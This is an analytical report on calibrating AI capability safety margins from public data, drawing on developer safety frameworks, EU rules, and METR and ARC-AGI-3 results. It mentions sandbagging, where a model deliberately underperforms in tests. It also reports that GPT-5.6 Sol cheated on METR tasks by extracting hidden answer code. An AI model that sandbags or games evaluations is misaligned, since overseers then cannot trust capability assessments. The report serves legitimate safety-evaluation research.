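# Can safety allowances for AI capability be calibrated from the data that exist?

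## What is a capability allowance, and what would it take to calibrate one?

A capability allowance is the gap an AI developer keeps between how capable a model appears in safety tests and the level of capability at which it would need stronger protection. Developers keep this gap because tests miss some abilities and because abilities keep growing after testing. Structural engineers similarly make beams stronger than the expected load requires, and they too started with little data. Calibrating an allowance means choosing its size so that the error it is meant to cover has no more than a stated probability of exceeding it. AI developers have so far set the size by judgement.

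### From a test score to a decision

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their most capable models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. They start from a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how, and what stops them today. From this they derive a capability threshold, a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which they must strengthen safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level would need stronger barriers against misuse and tighter security around its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it.

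Testers then try to find out how close the model is to the threshold. They give it tools and tasks drawn from the threat model, use a version that does not refuse, and check whether its failures come from the model or from the test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the team to argue in a written report that the threshold was sufficiently far away. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument held, and if it did not, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results. For the automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a possible crossing. The group weighs all the evidence, however, and can order deeper studies before it makes a recommendation to the leadership.

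In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the upper of its two levels, in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models "High". For several weeks, the company had to act on a capability that it had not yet established. After further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step.

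A score below the threshold is not enough to justify weaker safeguards, because the model may prove more capable in use than in testing. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale and a model scores 90. That score shows what one team got out of the model with one set of methods on one date. The decision about safeguards has to cover what users, thieves and the company's own engineers will get out of the model and its successors until the next full assessment. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. If capability in use is 12 points higher than the test showed, it will pass 100 while the weaker safeguards are still in place.

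### Three allowances

The elicitation shortfall is ability that a model already has but testers fail to bring out. They may have worded the prompt badly or given the model too little time, or the model may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial shortfall to be low.

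The size of the shortfall also depends on who tries next to draw out the capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on the view that outsiders may put significantly more effort into this than the company puts into its own assessment. The company makes an exception for AI research capabilities, where it does not expect others to put in more effort than it does. For these, it also uses evidence of how much its own research has sped up.

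Post-release enhancement means adding ability to a finished model through tools, better prompting, fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) or more computation at the time of use. A developer setting a capability allowance must decide whose additions to count. Anthropic's 2025 policy included headroom for a customer who modified the model through the company's own fine-tuning service and for a thief who improved a stolen copy in the months after testing. It counted only "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those within reach of a moderately resourced group, so the headroom did not cover an attacker with heavy custom infrastructure or confidential methods.

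A safety assessment has to leave room for capability growth, the rise in ability from one model to the next between two assessments. Under the 2025 policy, a new model that was only somewhat better than the last fully assessed one needed no further testing, so the old verdict had to hold for the new model too.

In practice the categories are hard to separate. If a user doubles a model's score with a cleverer prompt six months after release, the testers may have missed something or the user may have added something. A workable dividing line is whether the testers could have used the technique at the time of the assessment. But an outsider usually sees only two numbers, the ability that the assessment reported and the ability that somebody later showed. The difference between them is the assessment gap, and it can contain all three kinds of error at once.

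### What the European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, among others, wrote its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

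Measure 4.1 of that chapter contains the rule on allowances. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must incorporate a "safety margin" that is appropriate to the risk and accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The first concerns the sources of risk, such as capability improvement after the assessment. The second concerns the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The third, which is not about capability, is the chance that someone circumvents or disables the safeguards.

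The phrase about historical accuracy is the closest the Code comes to calibration. A signatory that took it seriously would compare its old assessments with what the models later proved able to do, and size the next margin accordingly. The Code doesn't require this, because the phrase is one of two examples joined by "or", and Measure 4.1 specifies no number, unit, probability or method for it.

Other measures would supply some of what calibration needs. Signatories must estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that their models have reached so far, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. That amounts to a forecast of capability growth that can later be checked. Measure 7.2 also requires them to describe their safety margins to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market, along with the foreseeable conditions in which their reasoning would no longer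 hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes an appendix that calls for state-of-the-art elicitation methods, matched to the abilities of likely misusers. Yet Measure 3.4 lets a company express the risk as a word such as "moderate", so a signatory can comply without stating a probability.

### The numbers developers have used

Anthropic's policy is the clearest record of what happens when a developer commits to specific numbers. The first version, from September 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold, and for new tests every three months. The buffer was in units of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model at 4x performs as well as the earlier model would have with four times the training computation.

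Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not "mature enough to make confident predictions" about the precise buffer needed. The company also conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal while capability rose smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The lack of suitable tests matters more for calibration than the choice of six over some other number, because without them the company could not check whether the buffer existed.

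The May 2025 version kept numbers for a different purpose, to decide when to reassess a model. A full reassessment was due when a new model reached 4x the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other enhancement had accumulated, whichever came first. Anthropic wrote in footnotes that effective compute was "fairly new", that the right way to measure it was an open research question, and that the company might replace it. Effective compute also leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Anthropic had no metric for their effect, so it used calendar time instead. It had lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. That was a sensible reason, but it concerned the testers' workload, not how fast models gain ability.

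Neither trigger is an allowance, because they fix how much change may pass unexamined but not how far below the threshold a model must be. For that distance the policy gave only the word "sufficiently". But the triggers imply a minimum, since a model that passed had to be able to gain almost 4x, and undergo almost six months of enhancement, without crossing the threshold. To judge whether it could, the company made what it called informal forecasts of how elicitation techniques would improve and how models would score at the next round. If a model came out just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than 4x.

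The version in force from July 2026 has no such multiple. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It does not say how much more capable that is. Earlier in the year, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

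Google DeepMind has used the word "buffer" since the first version of its framework, in May 2024, when it promised early warning tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before a model reached a critical level. The second version, of February 2025, added an alert threshold, a test result that flags when a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In version 3.1, of April 2026, the company defines alert thresholds as lying "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, but does not quantify "marginally". It may test more often, or move the alert, if the pace of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small. It may also move the alert after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the first alert was too cautious, but it means that a crossed alert need not count as evidence that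 the buffer was too small, so a record of such crossings would be hard to use for calibration. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but objected that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets no multiple and no calendar interval for reassessment. OpenAI reassesses every frontier model that it plans to release, major changes to how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The framework does not quantify what increase would be expected. On 18 August 2026, the company said that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the old levels in November, when, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches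 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it rated its new model for security researchers Critical, up from High for its predecessor.

### The calibration problem

Let *T* be the threshold, *M* the capability that the assessment reported, and *C* the highest capability that anyone shows before the next full assessment. The assessment gap is *G* = *C* − *M*. With an allowance *a*, the developer judges the model safe only if *M* + *a* ≤ *T*. A developer that follows this rule can be caught out only when the gap is larger than the allowance. The calibration problem is therefore to find the smallest *a* for which

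P(*G* > *a*) ≤ *p*

where *p* is the exceedance probability that the developer or regulator will tolerate. If *p* is 5%, *a* is the distance that 95 gaps in 100 would stay within.

A developer could instead fit a separate allowance for each source of error and add them up. If the shortfall, the enhancement and the growth each exceed their own allowance at most 5% of the time, the total gap exceeds the combined allowance at most 15% of the time, however the three are related. Guaranteeing 5% overall this way means holding each source to about 1.7%, or one assessment in sixty, and errors that rare are the hardest to estimate from a short record. The sum can also be larger than necessary. If the three errors were independent and followed bell curves with the same standard deviation, the three 5% allowances together would reach 4.9 of those standard deviations above the average total gap, when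 2.85 would be enough to hold the total to 5%.

Either way, the developer needs a unit, a set of past gaps, a reason to think the next gap will resemble them, and a value for *p*.

Effective compute is the obvious candidate for the unit. Its multiples compound, so a 2x shortfall followed by 4x growth makes an 8x gap, which a 6x buffer would not cover. With a 4x trigger, a 6x buffer leaves only a factor of 1.5 for everything else. But testers measure success rates on tasks, and thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help. Expressing either in effective compute requires establishing how scores on dangerous tasks rise with compute and where on that curve the threshold falls. Ratings are even less useful, because they give only a level. OpenAI's move from High to Critical shows that its cyber models rose a level, but not how much their abilities differed.

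A past gap can be used to calibrate an allowance if we have a reported capability, a later and higher one on the same scale, and the time between them. Some of these gaps will be documented surprises, meaning publicly recorded gaps larger than the assessors had allowed for. Small gaps matter just as much, because a record of only surprises would make every allowance look inadequate. Few usable pairs of results exist.

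Past gaps also have to be relevant. The reference class is the set of cases an analyst treats as comparable, and stationarity is the assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Anthropic relied on an assumption of this kind in 2024 when it was reassured by smooth scaling. A footnote in its 2026 policy compares a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year with a doubled rate of progress, under which it grows 81-fold. By a rough calculation, effective compute would grow 3x in six months at the first pace and 9x at the second. An allowance fitted perfectly to six months of growth at the old pace would be too small by a factor of three.

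The data cannot determine *p*, because it depends on how bad it would be to cross the threshold and on how many assessments there are. Suppose five developers each make four assessments a year and accept a 5% chance each time that the gap exceeds the allowance. Together they should expect one exceedance a year, and if the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. If they accept a 1% chance instead, the chance of at least one falls to 18%. Many exceedances would do no harm, because a model far below the threshold can exceed its allowance without crossing the threshold. But for a model that only just passed its assessment, any exceedance puts its capability over the threshold. Neither the Code nor the three companies' frameworks name a value for *p*.

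## How many usable observations of AI capability gaps exist?

The public record appears to hold about four comparisons that could help calibrate an allowance for elicitation shortfall, and none for post-release enhancement. Calibration needs a pair of results for the same model, which exists only if somebody goes back to the model and tries again. The record covers many more models than that. About 26 models set a new record between March 2023 and September 2026 on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had scored 33 models by January and counted 17 of them as state of the art.

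The records are more useful for capability growth, but they still provide fewer than 26 usable observations. If an allowance has to last six months, the 42-month index contains only seven non-overlapping periods of that length. Records came about every seven weeks on average, so several usually fall within the same six months.

### When better settings brought out more

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Software called a harness shows the model the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used the same simple harness for every company's models to make the comparison fair.

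OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

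This is the clearest public example of an elicitation shortfall. The model had the ability, but the testers had not used settings that were available and would have shown it. ARC Prize cared more about a fair comparison than about the best score each model could reach. The higher score came from the model's developer, which had an obvious interest in it, but ARC Prize's own results for a later model suggest the same kind of shortfall.

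In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, the same two features that had helped Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The gap was 36 points at the maximum reasoning effort (62.7% against 98.6%) and 80 points at low effort (17.5% against 98.0%). Scores stop at 100%, so the benchmark cannot measure any further ability that the better harness brought out. ARC Prize published both sets of results together, so nobody underestimated Astra, but the gap shows how much a tester with only the Standard harness would have missed.

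METR (2026) looked for a similar effect in software tasks in February and did not find one. METR normally runs models in its own simple harnesses, one of which just lets the model act, see the result and act again. Claude Code and Codex might well draw out more capability, since Anthropic and OpenAI built them around their own models, but neither did better than METR's default, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's earlier tests had similar results.

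### When only the measurement changed

Several other cases look like gaps because a model's published number moved, although nobody had found any new ability. Most of them come from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

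1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Both numbers depend on which tasks are in the set.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 and the one for GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. It had also changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software. The results were almost identical, at 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3.

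A model's estimated horizon can change without any new test runs. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. In another experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit failures on easy tasks.

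GPT-5.6 Sol caused a larger problem in June. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

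All of this affects the assessment gap, though none of it is an elicitation shortfall. In the notation *G* = *C* − *M*, these are errors in *M*, the reported capability, and a developer would have to allow for them even if users never got anything new out of the model. How to interpret Sol's result also depends on the threat. If the threat is hacking, a model that breaks into its own test environment may have shown a relevant skill, and 11.3 hours would then be the wrong figure to start from.

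After testing GPT-5, METR also forecast that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through a model copying itself and operating beyond human control. When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found a low-risk, on-trend improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The forecast held, but it had no numerical threshold, so the remaining margin can't be measured.

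| Model and test | First result | Later or alternative result | Difference | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% on the official harness | 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings | +25.0 points | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the Standard harness | 99.9% when ARC Prize used the Provider Adapter, same day | +37.2 points | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, time horizon | METR's default harness | Claude Code did no better | None found | Yes |
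| GPT-5, time horizon | METR's default harness | Codex did no better | None found | Yes |
| GPT-5, time horizon | 138 min on the old tasks | 214 min on the new tasks | +76 min (+55%) | Yes |
| o3, time horizon | 94 min on the old tasks | 121 min on the new tasks | +27 min (+29%) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4, time horizon | 86 min on the old tasks | 101 min on the new tasks | +15 min (+18%) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, time horizon | 289 min on the old tasks | 320 min on the new tasks | +31 min (+11%) | Yes |
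| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, time horizon | 56 min on the old tasks | 60 min on the new tasks | +4 min (+7%) | Yes |
| GPT-4 (version 0314), time horizon | 5.4 min on the old tasks | 3.5 min on the new tasks | −1.9 min (−35%) | Yes |
| GPT-4 (version 1106), time horizon | 8.5 min on the old tasks | 3.6 min on the new tasks | −4.9 min (−57%) | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, time horizon | 11 h 59 min on all tasks | 7 h 11 min on private tasks only | −4 h 48 min (−40%) | Yes, same runs |
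| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | 11.3 h with cheating as failure | 71 h without the cheating runs; over 270 h with cheating as success | +60 h; more than +258 h | Yes, same runs |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR expected low risk from incremental successors | Low-risk, on-trend successor at 162 min | No numerical forecast | No |

Only the two ARC-AGI-3 cases and the two harness checks compare weaker with stronger elicitation of the same model on the same test. No assessor stated an allowance in advance for any row, so strictly speaking the table contains no documented surprise. No row measures the distance to a danger threshold either. METR judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but OpenAI does not express that level in hours.

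Post-release enhancement has no row because the known examples lack an earlier score for the same model on the same task. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, collect several such examples in *Position*. One is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. Another is a small open model that matched a much larger one after researchers found a better way to use computation when running it. In a third, a state-sponsored Chinese group built an elaborate attack system around Claude Code.

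The largest figure they cite, in a unit close to effective compute, comes from earlier research, which found that specialised data sets can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would. Anthropic's old buffer was sixfold. The comparison is loose, because the thousandfold figure describes what such data can do in some cases and not what a typical user adds, but it suggests that the upper end of the range may be very far from the middle.

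Some evidence also suggests gaps in the other direction. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks on real projects than benchmark horizons imply. If he is right, a test score can overstate what a model does for an ordinary user. That is little reason to shrink an allowance, which has to cover the most that anyone gets out of the model.

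### Why the cases are not independent

The two ARC-AGI-3 results come from the same benchmark, developer and two settings, so it is fairer to count them as one discovery that ARC Prize confirmed on a second model than as two separate surprises. METR's remeasurements have the same problem. The estimates for all five models from 2025 rose and those for both versions of GPT-4 fell, as one would expect if the new tasks shifted every estimate in a way that depends on the model's strength. The March correction also lowered the estimates for the recent models together.

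Dependence also comes from the way companies build and test models. A company's successive models usually share much of their training method, their engineers and their testers, so testers who overlook a technique on one model may well overlook it on the next. Techniques also spread between companies. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company can keep its model to itself, but the recipe for an effective harness spreads freely once people know it. One invention can therefore open a gap in many models from many developers at about the same time, and we would learn about only one invention from all those gaps.

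A standard formula shows how much information this costs. If *n* observations all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. The same holds for estimating how often gaps exceed an allowance, if ρ is the correlation between exceedances. With ρ at 0.3, the 26 record-setting models are worth about three independent observations, and no number of further models would bring the total above 3.4. With ρ at 0.5, four harness comparisons are worth 1.6. Nobody can estimate ρ from so few cases, so these values only illustrate how quickly the information shrinks.

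The cases are also hard to pool because they use different units. ARC-AGI-3 scores compare a model's actions with those of people, while METR's horizons are lengths of human work, and no published conversion links them. Even within one benchmark, which gap is larger can depend on the scale. Astra's gap is larger in percentage points, at 37 against Sol's 25, but Sol's is larger as a ratio because its score almost tripled while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. To judge which miss was worse, an analyst would need a threat model to determine how much a point on the benchmark matters.

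The units don't last long either. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set of tasks, so that set cannot give a reliable first measurement of the strongest models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That was sensible, but each change of task set makes older scores harder to compare with newer ones. METR can make them comparable only by running the old models again, and in January it did so for 14 of 33. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, so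 outsiders can't retest them to find out what the first test missed.

### Which gaps reach the public

Large gaps make better news stories than small ones. When Astra came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without the caveat. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large rise. Gaps collected from news reports would have mixed harness effects with differences between models.

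Findings of no gap are rarely published. METR published its finding about Claude Code and Codex because its own measurements depended on the answer, but a developer has little reason to announce that better settings made no difference. OpenAI wrote that Sol was not the first case in which a surprisingly low public score turned out to be caused by a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning, but it did not list the earlier cases.

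Selective publication can greatly distort an estimate. In the table, better settings produced a large gain in two of the four harness comparisons. Suppose the true share is only 10%, and people publish 80% of the comparisons with a large gain but only 10% of those without one. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the public would see 80 with a large gain and 90 without one. The observed share would be 47%, almost the same as in the table. So the public record is compatible with shortfalls being either common or fairly rare.

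Gaps in dangerous capabilities may instead be underreported. OpenAI had a good reason to show that its model was better at puzzle games than people thought. A developer that reports underestimating a model's ability to help with weapons would have to admit that its safety assessment was wrong, and perhaps that it released the model with too little protection. Publishing the details might also help attackers. The public record may thus contain too many gaps on ordinary benchmarks and too few on the tests that matter for thresholds, and each bias would need its own correction.

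### What stays inside the companies

Developers hold much of the data that calibration needs. They have results from checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in training, many of which the public never sees. They know which prompts and tools their testers tried, and when a better method raised a score. They may also hold written forecasts, like the informal ones Anthropic made under its 2025 policy. The public record lacks forecasts paired with the results that followed.

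In November, METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic that made it clearer how much this material can add. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October to data on training and computation, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models. METR's interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes both figures, so the public one was not badly wrong, but outsiders could not have known that. The newsletter thezvi goes further, arguing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still claim there had been one jump and no lasting change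 of pace, and that the internal results rule this out.

Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR conceded that the report did not make the evidence transparent and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

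Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic may redact its regular risk reports for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It has to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model it believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also request a review. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report and comment in public, normally within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or size, but they can criticise the report and say whether the redactions were justified.

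That is serious access, but the policy doesn't direct it at calibration. Reviewers have to assess the information, the reasoning and the redactions. Anthropic has to look back at changes in its safeguards and at decisions to use new models internally between reports. The policy requires neither to compare the last report's capability estimates with what the models later did, and a reviewer would need several reports in a row to do so.

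Independent testers work under similar limits. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR understood that the review was a check for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could still legally block conclusions that depended on non-public material, and METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

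The EU's AI Office may be in the best position to assemble the missing pairs. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to give the office a report on each model with all the relevant test results, an explanation of how testers drew out its abilities, and at least five random samples from each evaluation. Signatories may redact only what national security law requires. They must also describe how their next models may differ in capability, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Two reports on one model could supply both measurements needed for an assessment gap, along with the methods behind each.

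In practice, the second assessment of a model may often be missing. A company need not send the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. If companies release models often, the office could end up with many models, each assessed only once. The Code's near-miss records will not supply the missing data. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, so a model that does much better than its assessment without anything dangerous following is not a near miss.

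The office also has to respect commercial confidentiality, and the public gets at most a summary without sensitive details. But one provision of the Code could add to the public record. It requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

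Few companies seem to have anyone whose job would be to record forecasts and their outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. An internal audit team would be a natural choice for the job, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed what companies had written down, and some may do more than that.

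### What an outsider can estimate

The public numbers allow a rough estimate of one error, the change in a model's time horizon when METR changes its tasks. For the seven models in the table that METR measured on both sets, the ratio of new to old horizon ranges from 0.42 to 1.55. The standard deviation on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. If the ratios followed a bell curve on that scale, a twofold allowance would cover about 19 changes in 20. This fits METR's view that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Newsroom America reports that horizons in the original series doubled every four months, so at that pace a twofold allowance for measurement error alone would equal four months of progress.

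Even this estimate is weaker than it looks, because all seven models went through the same revision, so together they are close to a single observation of a revision's effect. The more open-ended tasks that METR added in November may also give different results.

Outsiders know that two ordinary settings can add 25 points or more to a benchmark score, but not how often elicitation shortfalls like this occur. They can collect more cases without anyone's permission by running released models through several harnesses and publishing every result. The cost is considerable but not prohibitive. ARC Prize's best runs of Astra cost about $26,000 on the Standard harness and $19,000 on the Provider Adapter. A few dozen such comparisons, chosen in advance, would remove much of the reporting bias, though not the dependence between models.

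They would still concern puzzle games and software tasks. The public version of a model normally refuses the tasks that matter most for weapons or hacking, so an outsider's tests measure refusals as well as ability. OpenAI did give METR a "railfree" version of Sol, but under the agreement that let the company block conclusions drawn from non-public information.

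## What can a handful of observations say about a rare large gap?

Five well-measured assessment gaps would be enough to set a rough allowance that the next gap would exceed about one time in six. They would not be enough to set one that it would exceed only one time in a thousand, because that allowance would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution, which five cases are too few to reveal. The public record contains fewer than five comparable gaps, but a developer may well have five in its private files.

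### Counting without a curve

With no assumption about the distribution, the natural allowance is the largest gap so far. Suppose the *n* past gaps and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Then each of the *n* + 1 gaps has the same chance of being the largest, and the chance that the next one sets a new record is

1 / (*n* + 1)

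If the next gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among five past gaps, the chance that it exceeds all of them is one in six, or about 17%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 past gaps, to 1% takes 99, and to 0.1% takes 999. A developer that collected one gap every six months would need nine and a half years to reach 19.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Gaps that share a cause, such as a testing team that always uses the same prompts, are still exchangeable with the next gap if the same team is responsible for it. They are not exchangeable with a gap at another company, or with the next gap if gaps have been growing over time. The rule also does not predict how far a new record will exceed the old one. A developer whose largest gap was 9x has about a 17% chance that the next gap will be larger, but that gap could be 10x or 1,000x.

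Alternatively, a developer could fix an allowance in advance and count how often later gaps exceed it. Suppose none of *n* gaps does. If the gaps are independent and each has the same chance *p* of exceeding the allowance, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

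When an allowance has held in all *n* assessments, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 such assessments the bound is about 10%. The approximation is poor for small *n*. After five it gives 60%, while the exact equation gives 45%, so an allowance that has held five times in a row could still fail almost half the time.

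Dependence between cases weakens the evidence further. Suppose none of the 26 record-setting models on Epoch AI's index had exceeded an allowance fixed in advance. If the cases were independent, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding it would be 11%. At a correlation of 0.3, the 26 cases would count as only three independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 63%.

A developer needs many more cases before it can confidently use its largest observed gap as an allowance. Each gap has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, so *n* independent gaps all fall below it with probability 0.95^*n*. That probability is 5.1% for 58 gaps and 4.8% for 59, so the developer needs at least 59 gaps to be 95% confident that the largest exceeds the 95th percentile. Engineers call a bound like this a 95/95 limit.

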